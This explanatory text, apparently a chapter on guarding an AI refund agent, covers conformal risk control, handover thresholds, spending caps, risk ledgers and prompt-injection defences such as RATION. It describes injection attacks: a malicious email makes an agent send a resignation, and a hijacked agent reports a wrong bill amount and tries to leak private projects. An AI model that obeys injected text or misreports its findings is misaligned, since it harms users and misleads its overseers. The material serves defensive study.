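The agent in the shop's first test paid undeserved refunds on 2% of requests, far too many for it to work alone. It could still be useful if it recognised the requests it was likely to get wrong and passed them to an employee. This handover, also called abstention or deferral, can reduce the failure rate without changing the model.

The agent needs a suspicion score for each request. The shop could get this score by asking the model how confident it is, or by asking it the same question several times and counting the disagreements. The agent then decides requests that score below a threshold and hands over the rest. Lowering the threshold lets fewer undeserved refunds through, but staff have to check more requests that the agent would have got right.

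### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a recipe for choosing the threshold. For the shop, it works like this:

1. Draw n past requests at random, let the agent decide and score each one, and have senior employees label the decisions.
2. Calculate the average loss at each possible threshold. A request has a loss of 1 if the agent would pay an undeserved refund, and 0 if it would hand the request over or not make that mistake.
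3. Add an imaginary request with the largest possible loss, B, to allow for the next request, whose loss nobody knows yet.
4. Choose the threshold with the fewest handovers that keeps the average, including the imaginary request, within the limit α.

If R̂(λ) is the average loss on the labelled requests at threshold λ, the condition is

n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The shop's limit for ordinary errors is 3 in 10,000, and B is 1. With 10,000 labelled requests, the threshold can therefore let through at most two failures. The agent alone would fail on about 200 of these requests, so the shop sets the threshold at the third-lowest suspicion score among those failures. The agent hands over every request that scores at or above the threshold. With fewer than 3,333 labelled requests, the imaginary request alone would break the limit, and the agent would have to hand over everything.

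To see why this works, suppose we already knew the next request's loss and chose a threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 requests within α. If old and new requests are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is also at most α. Since we don't know its loss, the method uses the largest possible value. The resulting threshold is at least as cautious, so it can't lead to more undeserved refunds.

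That last step fails for some other losses. When the agent becomes more cautious, the error rate among requests it decides itself can rise, because it may hand over a request it would have got right. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for such losses the method can miss its limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two parts and finds that the guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that a threshold chosen without a particular case does about as well on that case as one chosen with it. A loss that never rises with caution is one way to get stability, but there may be others.

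### Average and high-confidence guarantees

As an average over possible samples, this guarantee leaves room for bad luck. With 10,000 labelled requests, there is about a 42% chance that the chosen threshold has a true failure rate above 3 in 10,000, and a 6% chance that it is above 6 in 10,000. The same thing happened when Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to finding polyps in medical images, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have gone over 10%. (Some of this variation came from the test images, of which each split had only 781.)

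A director who wants to be 95% confident in the threshold the shop actually uses needs a different method. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) runs a hypothesis test on each threshold. It assumes that the threshold's failure rate is above the limit, and certifies the threshold only if the labelled cases would be very unlikely under that assumption. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so the method either requires stronger evidence for each one or tests them in a fixed order. With a fixed order, the shop would start with the most cautious threshold, move towards more permissive ones, and stop at the first it can't certify.

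With 10,000 labelled requests, the most permissive threshold the shop could certify this way would let through none of the 200 failures, compared with two under conformal risk control. The shop would therefore have to hand over every case at least as suspicious as the least suspicious failure. In return, the threshold would have at most a 5% chance of breaking the limit. In an image classification experiment that allowed a 10% chance of breaking its limit, one version of the method broke it in 10% of random splits.

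Learn then Test also works for losses that can rise as a system becomes more cautious, so it can limit the error rate among the cases the system answers. Only answered cases count as evidence about that rate, so if the agent decides 80% of requests, the shop needs about 12,500 labelled requests to get 10,000 that the agent decides.

A system can meet a limit on wrong answers per request even when a large share of the answers it gives are wrong, which a limit per answer would prevent. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) used conformal risk control to decide which answers a small mathematics model should submit. They based each answer's suspicion score on the words to which the model had assigned the lowest probabilities. On one set of hard problems, with a limit of wrong answers on at most 6.5% of problems, wrong answers fell from 30.3% of problems to 5.8%. But the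 model answered only about 22% of the problems, so roughly a quarter of its answers were wrong. That would be a poor result for a student who relies on those answers. The shop's budget counts undeserved refunds per request, so it can use the per-request limit, which is more lenient.

### The minimum handover rate

However the shop chooses its threshold, it must hand at least a certain number of cases to a person. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates this minimum from the average loss if the system answered everything (μ), the limit on average loss among answered cases (α), and the largest possible loss on one case (M).

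Let p be the share of cases the system answers. Answered cases contribute at most αp to the overall average loss, because their own average is within the limit. The others would have contributed at most M(1 − p). Therefore

μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p), so 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(M − α)

For the refund agent, μ is 0.02, α is 0.0003 and M is 1, so it must hand over at least 0.0197/0.9997, or 1.97% of requests. At that minimum, it would hand over about 19,700 requests a year and decide the other 980,300, about 294 of which would be failures. It can hand over this few only if the suspicion score is perfect, so that every request it hands over is one it would have got wrong.

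This simple calculation can save a team from a hopeless project. Kotte tested six open-weight models on eight datasets. The models got 80% of one set of factual questions wrong, so a 10% limit would require them to hand over at least 78% of the questions. When the models extracted data into a fixed format, their average loss was only 3.3%, so the same limit required no handovers. In 159 combinations where the raw risk exceeded the limit, no certified threshold handed over less than the calculated minimum.

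### Why real scores require more handovers

Kotte divides the handovers above the minimum into two parts. One arises when losses differ in size. If the shop measured losses in dollars, handing over a $20 claim would remove much less loss than handing over a $2,000 one, so a minimum based on the largest possible loss would be too low. This part is zero when every failure counts as a loss of 1.

The other part comes from scores that rank cases badly. AUROC, a common measure of ranking quality, is the probability that a score rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing. In Kotte's tests, the best general-purpose score measured how often a model's repeated answers agreed, and its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.82. Scores based on the probabilities the model assigned to its words mostly had AUROCs between 0.5 and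 0.6. Combining several scores improved the ranking slightly but never made it possible to certify a case where every individual score had failed.

These values are too low for the shop. To get from 200 failures in 10,000 requests to 3, the agent must hand over 98.5% of its failures. If the scores of right and wrong decisions follow two bell curves of equal width, an agent using a score with an AUROC of 0.82 would have to hand over about 81% of all requests to do this. Even with an AUROC of 0.99, it would have to hand over about 15%, or 150,000 requests a year. The most convincing failures look like ordinary requests, so catching nearly all failures means handing over many requests that the agent would have got right.

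### When the requests change

The threshold depends on past labelled requests. If the mix of requests changes but the failure rate within each kind stays the same, the shop can correct for the change by giving more weight to labelled cases of the kinds that have become more common. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their guarantee then holds.

The January sale raises furniture from 1% of requests to 20%, so each labelled furniture request counts 20 times. When the next request is for furniture, the imaginary request also counts 20 times. With 10,000 labelled requests, the imaginary one then adds about 20 in 10,000 to the average, well above the limit of 3 in 10,000. The agent would therefore have to hand over every furniture request until the shop had labelled many more of them.

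Larger changes can make the method fail altogether. Kotte chose thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, for example moving from news articles to social media posts, with a risk limit of 10%. Fixed thresholds broke the limit on 14 of 16 such transfers. An adaptive rule, which becomes stricter after errors and looser otherwise, did the same at all seven speeds Kotte tried. The models' raw risk on the new datasets was 40% to 84%, so even with a score that perfectly separated errors from correct answers, the system would have had to hand over between a third and four-fifths of cases. In the few runs that stayed within the limit, the system handed over nearly every case.

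When the data changed gradually, the adaptive rule reduced the number of configurations that exceeded the limit from 15 of 25 to one. But such rules guarantee the limit only as a long-run average. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) proves that this guarantee holds however the rule weights past requests, so it gives no basis for choosing one weighting over another. In the paper's tests, giving more weight to similar past requests brought no consistent improvement over simpler adaptive rules.

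Low limits cause another problem for these rules. The version Opoku and Banahene study keeps an error allowance that starts at α. Each request without a failure raises it by γα, and each failure lowers it by γ(1 − α), where γ is a step size. If the shop used this rule with a step size of 0.01, a single undeserved refund would push the allowance below zero. The agent would then hand about the next 3,200 requests to a person, more than a day's work for the whole shop. A smaller step size would avoid this, but the rule would respond more slowly to a real change.

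Kotte found that a more cautious monitor, which learned the right answer to every case, kept within the limit on all 16 transfers. On easier data, where the limit was achievable, it still answered 65% to 97% of cases. Kotte also proves that a system which learns the outcomes only of cases it answers can't guarantee a limit under arbitrary changes unless it answers nothing. The shop has the opposite gap, because employees judge every request the agent hands over, but nobody learns whether the agent's own payments were right without an audit.

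A method that hands over more cases whenever it meets a difficulty may be safe but useless. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a system to answer at least a stated share of new cases and to keep errors among its answers within a limit. If the shop had enough staff to review 5% of requests, it would require the agent to decide at least 95%. The method either certifies a threshold that meets both requirements or reports that it can't.

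The method needs labelled old cases to estimate the error rate and unlabelled new ones to estimate the share the system will answer. It needs more data as the required share approaches the highest achievable one. If the agent could safely decide 96% of requests, requiring 95.5% instead of 95% would halve the margin and roughly quadruple the number of labels needed. Liu and colleagues checked 1,024 simulated settings and found no violated guarantees. But the method could certify only eight of the settings when it had to estimate how the cases had changed, compared with 583 when it was given the exact change. When they tried to move a question-answering system from Wikipedia passages to news articles, the method certified no threshold. Their later analysis suggested that the required share was unachievable, in which case more data wouldn't have helped.

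### A guarantee at every round

A low average error rate over the long run does little to protect an organisation that could breach its contract after one bad week. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose contract allows errors in at most 5% of the answers its medical assistant releases. The hospital retrains the model every week, and the limit applies continuously to that hospital's own answers.

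Khosravi and Huo's method runs an e-process for each of 15 candidate thresholds. After every case, it updates the evidence that each threshold is safe. It then uses the most permissive threshold with enough evidence, or hands every case to a person if no threshold has enough. They prove that, under certain conditions on how the model and its scores change, the error rate among released answers is very likely to stay within the limit plus a margin at every round.

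The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of answers released. That is acceptable when the limit is 5% and the system releases thousands of answers. For the shop, if the constant of proportionality is 1, the margin would still be 10 in 10,000 after a million answers, more than three times the limit.

In 480 test runs on medical, legal, financial and other questions, the error rate never went over the limit. At the main settings, which allowed error rates of 5% to 25%, the method released about 53% of answers on average. It also stayed within the limit in 160 runs where the researchers deliberately put the questions in difficult orders. In nine of the 16 difficult settings, however, it handed every question to a person, although Khosravi and Huo write that it kept answering in every setting they tested.

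The method also needs a reliable automatic check on each output, such as a rule about drug doses, and the researchers leave imperfect checkers for future work. The shop has no such check for a broken vase, and having an employee judge every refund instead would leave little reason to use the agent. Khosravi and Huo describe a variant that checks only some outputs, which would suit the shop better.

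### Rare categories

A threshold that keeps the average failure rate within its limit can still allow a high failure rate in a rare category. If a limit α applies to all cases together, and a category makes up a share p of them, the failure rate within that category can be as high as α/p. Suppose 1% of customers ask for their refund to go to a different bank account. The limit of 3 in 10,000 would allow the agent to fail on 3% of those requests if it made no other errors.

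*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) studies this problem in tool calls, the structured instructions an agent sends to other software. In a call that sends an email, for example, text from a web page may reasonably influence the body field but should never determine the recipient field. In a test with prompt injection attacks and an overall risk limit of 10%, harmful changes got through in only 2.9% of all fields, but they got through in every attacked field that set a recipient or similar target.

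Researchers have proposed setting a separate limit and threshold for each role that a field can play, such as target, credential or content. They choose each threshold by conformal risk control, using only labelled fields with that role. With a limit of 1% on target fields, the failure rate for those fields was between 0% and 0.3% across six models. Methods that used a single threshold either exceeded the limit on some models, by as much as 20 percentage points, or blocked nearly all useful work on at least one. The separate thresholds were also strict, scoring only 9.4% to 14.9% on the researchers' measure of useful work. The suspicion score in this comparison had access to the attacker's text, which a real system would not have.

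Setting a separate threshold for each category requires enough examples of each. With n examples, the method can't support a limit below 1/(n + 1). Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 examples of credential fields in any sample, enough for a limit of about 4% at best, so they grouped the rarest roles together. For changes of bank account, the shop would need 3,333 labelled examples, which would take about four months to collect. Until then, it could hand all such requests to a person, which would take one employee's time. It should probably keep doing so afterwards, because fraudsters' new requests won't stay exchangeable with the old ones.

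### Counting the reviewers' errors

A handover prevents a failure only if the reviewer makes the right decision, which we have assumed so far. The agent would fail on 200 in every 10,000 requests. If it handed over all 200 and reviewers wrongly paid 5% of them, 10 undeserved refunds would get through, more than three times the limit of 3 in 10,000. Handing over more requests wouldn't reduce that number. To stay within the limit, reviewers would have to miss no more than 1.5% of these claims, even if the agent let none through itself.

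Suppose they miss 1%. About 2 in 10,000 then get past the reviewers, so the agent's own limit falls from 3 in 10,000 to 1. With the AUROC of 0.99 from before, this raises the handover rate from about 15% to 25%. (Reviewers may also pay some undeserved claims that the agent would have refused, which would add to the total.)

The shop defines an undeserved refund by a senior employee's verdict, so if senior employees also review the handovers, these mistakes won't show up. The shop should have a second senior employee judge a sample of the same requests without seeing the first verdict. It can also mix known undeserved claims into the queue. If reviewers catch all of 300 such claims, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1%, provided the planted claims are as convincing as the real ones.

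Reviewers may become less careful as handovers increase. With a perfect score, they would see only undeserved claims, but at a handover rate of 25%, about 8% of the cases they see would be undeserved. Someone who has just approved a dozen refunds may look less closely at the next. Reviewers may also defer to the agent if they can see what it would have decided, so they should record their own verdict before seeing the agent's.

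At ten minutes each, 250,000 handovers a year would keep about 25 employees busy. If an employee costs $30 an hour, each review costs $5 and the total is $1.25 million, much less than the $5 million it would cost to review everything or the $8 million the shop would lose if the agent worked alone. But under the same bell-curve assumption, the least suspicious requests the agent hands over have only about a 0.1% chance of being failures, so reviewing one costs $5 and saves about 40 cents on average.

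Improving the agent would make more sense. If engineers reduced its raw failure rate from 2% to 0.2%, the same score and reviewers could meet the limit with a handover rate of about 1.5%, which one or two employees could handle.

The shop must also plan for busy periods. If it employs just enough reviewers for normal demand and the January sale doubles handovers for a month, the reviewers will finish the sale with a normal month's work still waiting. Managers may then be tempted to raise the threshold or tell reviewers to hurry, and either would break the assumptions behind the limit. The shop should decide in advance that requests wait when the queue is full, and arrange extra trained reviewers for the sale so that honest customers don't wait too long.

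## Limiting the damage an agent can do

The safeguards so far depend on a person or a model judging whether a refund is deserved. A good enough forgery can get past all of them: the agent, the suspicion score and the reviewer. The shop can also limit how much a wrong decision costs. Ordinary software can enforce such limits by comparing amounts, dates and card numbers, without anyone having to judge whether a photograph of a vase is genuine.

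### Permissions, caps and delays

The most basic limit is on which actions the agent can take. If the shop wants employees to handle every request to pay a refund into a different bank account, it can make the payment service reject any refund from the agent that doesn't go to the card used for the order. Then, even if a customer persuades the agent to send the money elsewhere, the payment won't go through.

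Most organisations grant much wider permissions than their software needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. The paper also describes a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues of one project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The assistant needs two tools that can read that project, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every project the user can reach.

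Spending caps need more thought because they must leave room for honest refunds. The larger shop must allow single refunds of at least $2,000, or customers couldn't return laptops. It receives about 2,700 requests a day, so at $400 each it may pay about $1 million a day in honest refunds. The daily cap must be higher than that. A cap of $1.2 million would stop a runaway agent from emptying the shop's account, but fraudsters could take $200,000, the whole year's risk budget, in one day without reaching the cap.

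Narrower caps work better. Suppose no customer can receive more than $2,000 a month without an employee's approval. A gang would then need at least 20 customer accounts, each with an order to claim on, to take $40,000 in a month, the shop's yearly limit for losses from attacks. The cap makes a large fraud slow and expensive, although it doesn't make any single fraud less likely to succeed.

A delay helps if someone is likely to notice the problem before the delay ends. Suppose a gang takes $40,000 a day and staff spot the pattern after two days. If the shop pays immediately, it loses $80,000. If it holds every payment for three days, it can cancel them all and lose nothing, though honest customers also have to wait. Store credit also helps, because the shop can cancel it until the customer spends it.

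A spending cap cannot prevent harm from actions that cost nothing, such as sending an email, so these actions need separate rules. In a demonstration in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a malicious email leads an agent to send its user's resignation to the chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. A rule that lets the agent write emails but not send them would prevent this.

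The software that enforces these limits is small enough to check. Parkinson and colleagues propose a program that issues permissions to agents for short periods, and suggest testing it with a model checker, a tool that tries every sequence of requests up to a set length and looks for one that breaks the rules. Making sure that the agent has no way around the program is harder. For example, one of the agent's tools may hold its own password or keep using an old one.

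### The irreversibility budget

Agents can each stay within their own limits and still, together, exceed the total risk an organization is willing to take. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, imagine a company with fifty purchasing agents, each of which looks after one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000. The company is willing to risk at most $250,000 over a trading day. When a supplier's prices start to rise sharply, it makes sense for every agent to buy at once. Each order is within its agent's limit, but together they commit the company to more than a million dollars.

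The proposed remedy is a shared ledger, maintained by software that the agents can't alter. Before an agent acts, the software estimates how much the company would permanently lose after cancelling what it could and claiming any compensation. It then charges the budget an amount that this loss should exceed only 5% of the time. In a simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average but sometimes much less, so the charge is 52% of the value. An order for $15,000 therefore uses $7,800 of the budget.

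The software then checks the ledgers of the agent, its workflow and the whole company. If the charge fits on all three, the software reserves it on all of them in a single step, so that two agents can't both claim the last of the budget. If any ledger lacks room, the software denies the order or refers it to someone who can approve an exception. The software confirms the charge once the order goes through. If the agent abandons the order, the software cancels the reservation and frees the money. The company's ledger has room for 32 orders of $15,000, so the software turns down the 33rd.

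The same mechanism would help with the customer who claimed twice within a minute for one vase. If the shop kept a ledger for each order, the first claim would reserve the refund, leaving nothing for the second, even if the order record was out of date.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated the fifty agents 300 times. With limits only on the size and frequency of each agent's orders, the company overspent in every run, and its lasting losses averaged 2.4 times the $250,000 limit (about $600,000). With a thousand agents and the same company limit, those losses reached 48 times the limit ($12 million). The ledger kept losses within the limit in every run, whatever the number of agents. Losses with the ledger averaged about 48% of the limit, which is expected because a full ledger holds about $480,000 of orders, and a quarter of that is $120,000.

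A simpler safeguard would be to stop all the agents as soon as losses reach the limit. In the simulation, the company's losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when they were visible at once, but at 2.2 times the limit when they took 50 of the trading day's 1,000 time steps to appear. The shop would be in a far worse position, because it may take six weeks to discover a fraudulent claim. The ledger avoids this problem by charging for the loss in advance.

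The ledger also did well against an attacker who split a transfer of $1.5 million into many small payments. The agents' own limits let all of it through. The ledger let through $459,000 however finely the attacker split it, because the charge depends on the amount of money and not on the number of payments. (That is more than $250,000 because the ledger charges only for the part the company is likely to lose.)

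The ledger improved safety but prevented some useful work. It allowed only 14% of the purchases that agents proposed during the rush, and once the agents had spent the day's budget, ordinary purchases had to wait too. Doubling the budget let more through, but losses then exceeded the original limit in up to 33% of runs. Letting a person approve a limited number of exceptions, recorded separately, worked better. This allowed 93% of purchases after the rush and put an extra $75,000 at risk, which somebody had knowingly accepted.

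### Wrong prices and shared losses

The ledger guarantees that the charges stay within the budget, provided that agents can't spend under each other's names and all copies of the ledger agree. The guarantee extends to real losses only if the charges are also accurate. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested what happens when the charges are wrong.

When the software charged half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. Charging 26% of each order's value leaves room in the ledger for about $960,000 of orders. These lose $240,000 on average, so losses only slightly above average exceed the limit. Charging four times the correct amount kept losses down, but the agents could carry out only 5% of their proposed purchases by value. An organisation that is unsure of the correct charge should therefore set it too high. People soon complain when the software blocks their work, but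 nobody notices that a charge is too low until the losses occur.

Wrong labels did more damage. When colluding agents falsely labelled final transfers as refundable, the ledger undercharged for them, about $1 million got through, and losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. The proposed defence is to determine each action's type from the tool that carries it out, not from what the agent declares. If the software can't identify an action, it charges the highest rate that might apply.

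Losses with a shared cause are harder to protect against. In one test, the event that made all the agents buy also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%. Orders placed during the event lost three-quarters of their value on average, but the software had charged for only about half. Losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the ledger showed nothing wrong. Raising the charges during the event helped only if the software detected it almost immediately. With a delay of five time steps in a 50-step event, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than never detecting the event.

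Agents do tend to act together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 records of agents working through two public benchmarks. When agents with different tasks came across the same planted instruction, 84% of them on average took the same outside action, such as sending a message or making a payment. The shop should expect something similar, because copies of one model decide all its refunds. But this is evidence only that many agents may spend at once, which a shared ledger can handle. We can't tell from it how often the money also becomes harder to recover, which is what broke the limit in the simulation.

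The pricing method itself would cause problems for the shop because the charge is a value at risk, which can be zero for a rare loss, as it was for the bank's loans. The shop's original agent wrongly paid only 2% of requests, so at the 95% level every refund would carry a charge of zero. At the 99% level, the charge would be the full refund, and the agent would use up the year's $200,000 on its first 500 refunds, in less than five hours. The shop could instead charge the average loss, which is $8 per refund for that agent, but then the ledger would be only as accurate as the shop's estimate of the agent's failure rate.

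Mohammadi and Bindschaedler accept that a ledger can use other measures of risk, and they call pricing the main open problem. They also point out that their simulation never returned money to the budget after a cancellation, so the ledger probably looks more restrictive than it would be in practice. Another bias makes the ledger look safer than it would be in practice, because they knew the correct prices when they built the simulation and a real company would have to learn them.

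### Attackers who keep trying

The shop's budget allows 1 successful attack in 10,000 requests, or 100 a year. If its defences stop 99% of attempts, the shop stays within budget when attackers try 10,000 times a year, but if they try 100,000 times, 1,000 attacks will succeed. The shop has little control over how often they try.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give an attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure will usually do better, and once an attempt succeeds, the attacker can repeat it.

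The programmer Simon Willison (2025) rejects the argument that a defence against prompt injection is worthwhile if it works 99% of the time. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into, say, a search box. Programmers can prevent that attack completely by sending commands and data to the database separately. If their defences had been only 99% effective, no service that relied on an SQL database would be safe.

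Language models don't separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence and predicts what comes next. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. Organisations should treat it as a residual risk and be wary of products that claim to stop it. If they can't tolerate that risk, the task may not suit a language model.

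OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it with scams aimed at people. It had trained a model to attack its own browser agent. The attacking model could try an idea on a simulated agent, read the agent's reasoning and improve the attack before using it. It found strategies that human testers had missed, including some that guided the agent through dozens of steps. OpenAI then trained the browser agent to resist them. This makes attacks harder, but it can address only the kinds of attack already found.

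Results published since then show progress on some tasks and much less on others. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. By the rule of three, 200 independent failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 1.5%, and an attacker with a new idea might do better. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

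The figures for Opus 4.6 also show that treating attempts as independent can exaggerate the risk. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% after eight attempts, and success would have been practically certain after 200. Some of the test cases must have been much harder to attack than others. The shop therefore can't calculate its risk from the single-attempt success rate and has to test repeated attempts.

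Since some attacks will succeed, David C recommends putting more effort into ordinary software that restricts what the model can do, and relying less on keeping malicious text away from it. One simple rule is that when a model reads something from a stranger, its permissions should drop to the stranger's. The refund agent can't follow this rule completely, because its job is to approve refunds, which customers can't do themselves. But it could follow the rule in everything else. For example, it doesn't need to see other customers' orders while reading one customer's message.

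### From secret documents to AI agents

The idea of giving users a risk budget is older than AI agents. In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, reported to the Defense Department on its system for protecting secrets. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the group wanted the country to decide how many secret documents it could tolerate losing each year, then share information more widely until the risk reached that level, "but no higher". The group argued that the number had to be above zero, because every operation involves some risk and a limit of zero would stop them all.

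JASON also wanted decisions to depend on the risk of each transaction, as The Washington Times (2004) explained. The existing system classified a document by how much damage its disclosure could do. But showing the document once on a secure screen is less risky than giving the same person a paper copy.

*Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007) defines the risk of an access as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of that damage. The computer allows any access whose risk is below a lower boundary and denies any whose risk is above an upper one. For access between the two, users can draw on a personal line of risk credit. Suppose disclosing a document would do 1,000 units of damage and the chance of misuse is 1%. The risk is 10 units, so if the lower boundary is 4, the access uses 6 units of the user's credit.

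Cheng and colleagues write that the organisation's total risk always stays below the sum of these credit lines. This seems too strong, because an access with a risk below the lower boundary doesn't count against a user's credit line. A user could open 1,000 documents with a risk of 3 units each, for a total of 3,000, without using any credit. A budget has to count small risks too if people or agents can take them in large numbers.

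Few organisations adopted such systems. Parkinson and colleagues describe some of the designers' worries, for example that people would find the constant decisions a burden, or would use up their remaining budget before it expired. An AI agent can compare a dozen actions by how much of its budget each would use, without getting tired. But the threat of an audit doesn't deter it, so software has to enforce its budget.

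Parkinson and colleagues propose a budget that an agent uses up for each minute it holds extra permissions. More powerful permissions and repeated requests use it up faster. They illustrate this with a hijacked coding agent that tries to collect its user's 48 private projects, one a minute, and publish them. The agent gains access to eight before it has too little budget left for another. Ten minutes later the budget is empty, and the software withdraws access to all eight. A fixed rule, not the budget, prevents the leak by forbidding any session that has handled both untrusted text and private data from writing to a public place. The illustration is a short simulation with invented settings, and Parkinson and colleagues stress that such a budget limits what an agent can reach, not how much harm it does, because data can leak within seconds.

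### RATION

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari et al., 2026) applies JASON's idea to prompt injection and tests it on working agents. Before a task begins, a language model reads the user's request and writes down any limits it contains. For instance, if the user asks the agent to email a quote to one person, the agent may email only that person. Limits can also cap single amounts or totals, such as $200 per transfer or three emails altogether. The model receives only the user's request at this stage, so an attacker's text can't influence the limits.

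RATION also derives rules from records of similar tasks. These rules list the tools the agent may use and set thresholds for the total number of tool calls, the number that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text the model processes. Each threshold is the level that 95% of the earlier tasks stayed within. Ordinary software checks every tool call and blocks any that breaks a limit from the request or uses an unlisted tool. If a call would exceed a threshold, the software holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider.

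DTap, the hardest of the four benchmarks, covers 14 fields of work and uses attacks that another AI agent developed. RATION reduced the share of successful attacks on it from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the share of users' tasks that agents completed while under attack rose from 65.7% to 69.1%. Another defence reduced successful attacks to 11.2%, but agents using it completed only 27.3% of tasks. On the other three benchmarks, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded against RATION.

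At 16.5%, an attacker would still need only about six independent attempts, on average, for one success. The fixed rules also did most of the work. Du and colleagues added the controls one at a time and measured the percentage of attacks that succeeded on a benchmark called AgentDyn and on the telecoms part of DTap:

| Controls in use | AgentDyn | DTap (telecoms) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 42.3 |
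| Limits on single actions, from the request | 22.4 | 17.2 |
| Also limits on totals, from the request | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| Also the list of allowed tools | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Also thresholds from earlier tasks | 1.4 | 6.4 |

The thresholds stopped most of the remaining attacks on AgentDyn, but agents completed only 57.3% of tasks there, down from 63.6%. On the telecoms tasks, the thresholds stopped no further attacks. The approach also helped prevent agents from reacting unsafely to ordinary errors. For example, when a web page was missing, an agent might start searching places the user had never mentioned. This happened in 83.3% of runs without a defence and in none with RATION.

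The researchers also let an attacking program refine its attacks against RATION, using up to 200 runs of the agent per task. On the telecoms tasks, the success rate rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. All the successful attacks tampered with the descriptions that tell an agent what its tools do, which RATION assumes an attacker can't change. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each task and repeated the attacks, the success rate fell to 1.2%. A company that writes its own tools can protect their descriptions, but one that gets them from outside suppliers would need a similar check.

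This kind of control can't stop an agent from misreporting what it finds. In one of the successful attacks, a user asked how much was owed on an internet bill. The agent looked up the right customer and found the right amount, $75.89, but reported $80. RATION didn't prevent this because the agent had used a permitted tool correctly, and RATION doesn't check whether an agent's answers are true.

### Thresholds that rise

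Du and colleagues set each of RATION's thresholds so that about 5% of ordinary tasks exceed it. With three thresholds, up to 15% of ordinary tasks will exceed at least one. If the shop sent all these cases to employees, it would add between 50,000 and 150,000 reviews a year. RATION instead leaves the decision to the agent. After each intervention, RATION multiplies the threshold by 1.5 so that it doesn't keep interrupting the agent at the same level of activity.

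Each intervention raises the threshold by half, so a threshold of 10 actions reaches about 114 after six interventions. An agent can therefore take 100 actions after six interventions and 1,000 after twelve. The rule sets no upper limit, and it relies on the judgement of an agent that an attacker may already have misled. The results on AgentDyn suggest that agents often drop the attacker's instructions when asked to think again, but an agent that insists on following them can carry on.

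Raising a limit each time the agent reaches it may be acceptable for counts of tool calls, which are only a sign that something could be wrong, but it would be a mistake for limits on money. If the shop's cap of $2,000 per customer per month rose by half each time the agent reached it, one customer could receive about $259,000 after twelve interventions, more than the whole year's risk budget. RATION's own limits on money don't rise, because they come from the user's request.

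Parkinson and colleagues take the opposite approach: each repeated request uses more of the agent's budget than the last. This protects better against an agent that an attacker controls, but it also penalises an honest agent that has to retry because a connection failed. The shop could compromise by letting a threshold rise once and sending the case to an employee the next time. Du and colleagues chose their rule for benchmarks in which agents work alone, and they expect a user, where one is present, to decide whether the agent may continue.

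### Charging agents like an insurer

Some researchers want to price an AI agent's actions the way insurers price rare losses. In *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), before the agent takes any action with outside consequences, software calculates a toll that depends on how much riskier the action is than a safe default agreed in advance. The agent may go ahead only if what remains of a fixed reserve covers the toll. Otherwise the software substitutes a safer action or refers the case to someone else.

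For the refund agent, the safe default might be to leave the claim for an employee. If a $400 claim has a 1% chance of being undeserved, and the employee would almost certainly notice, paying it immediately adds about $4 to the expected loss, so the toll would be $4 plus a margin for error. A companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), presents such tolls as a way to build insurance or a warranty into the agent. According to the paper, the software can't assess each step separately, because the risk of an action depends on what the agent may do next.

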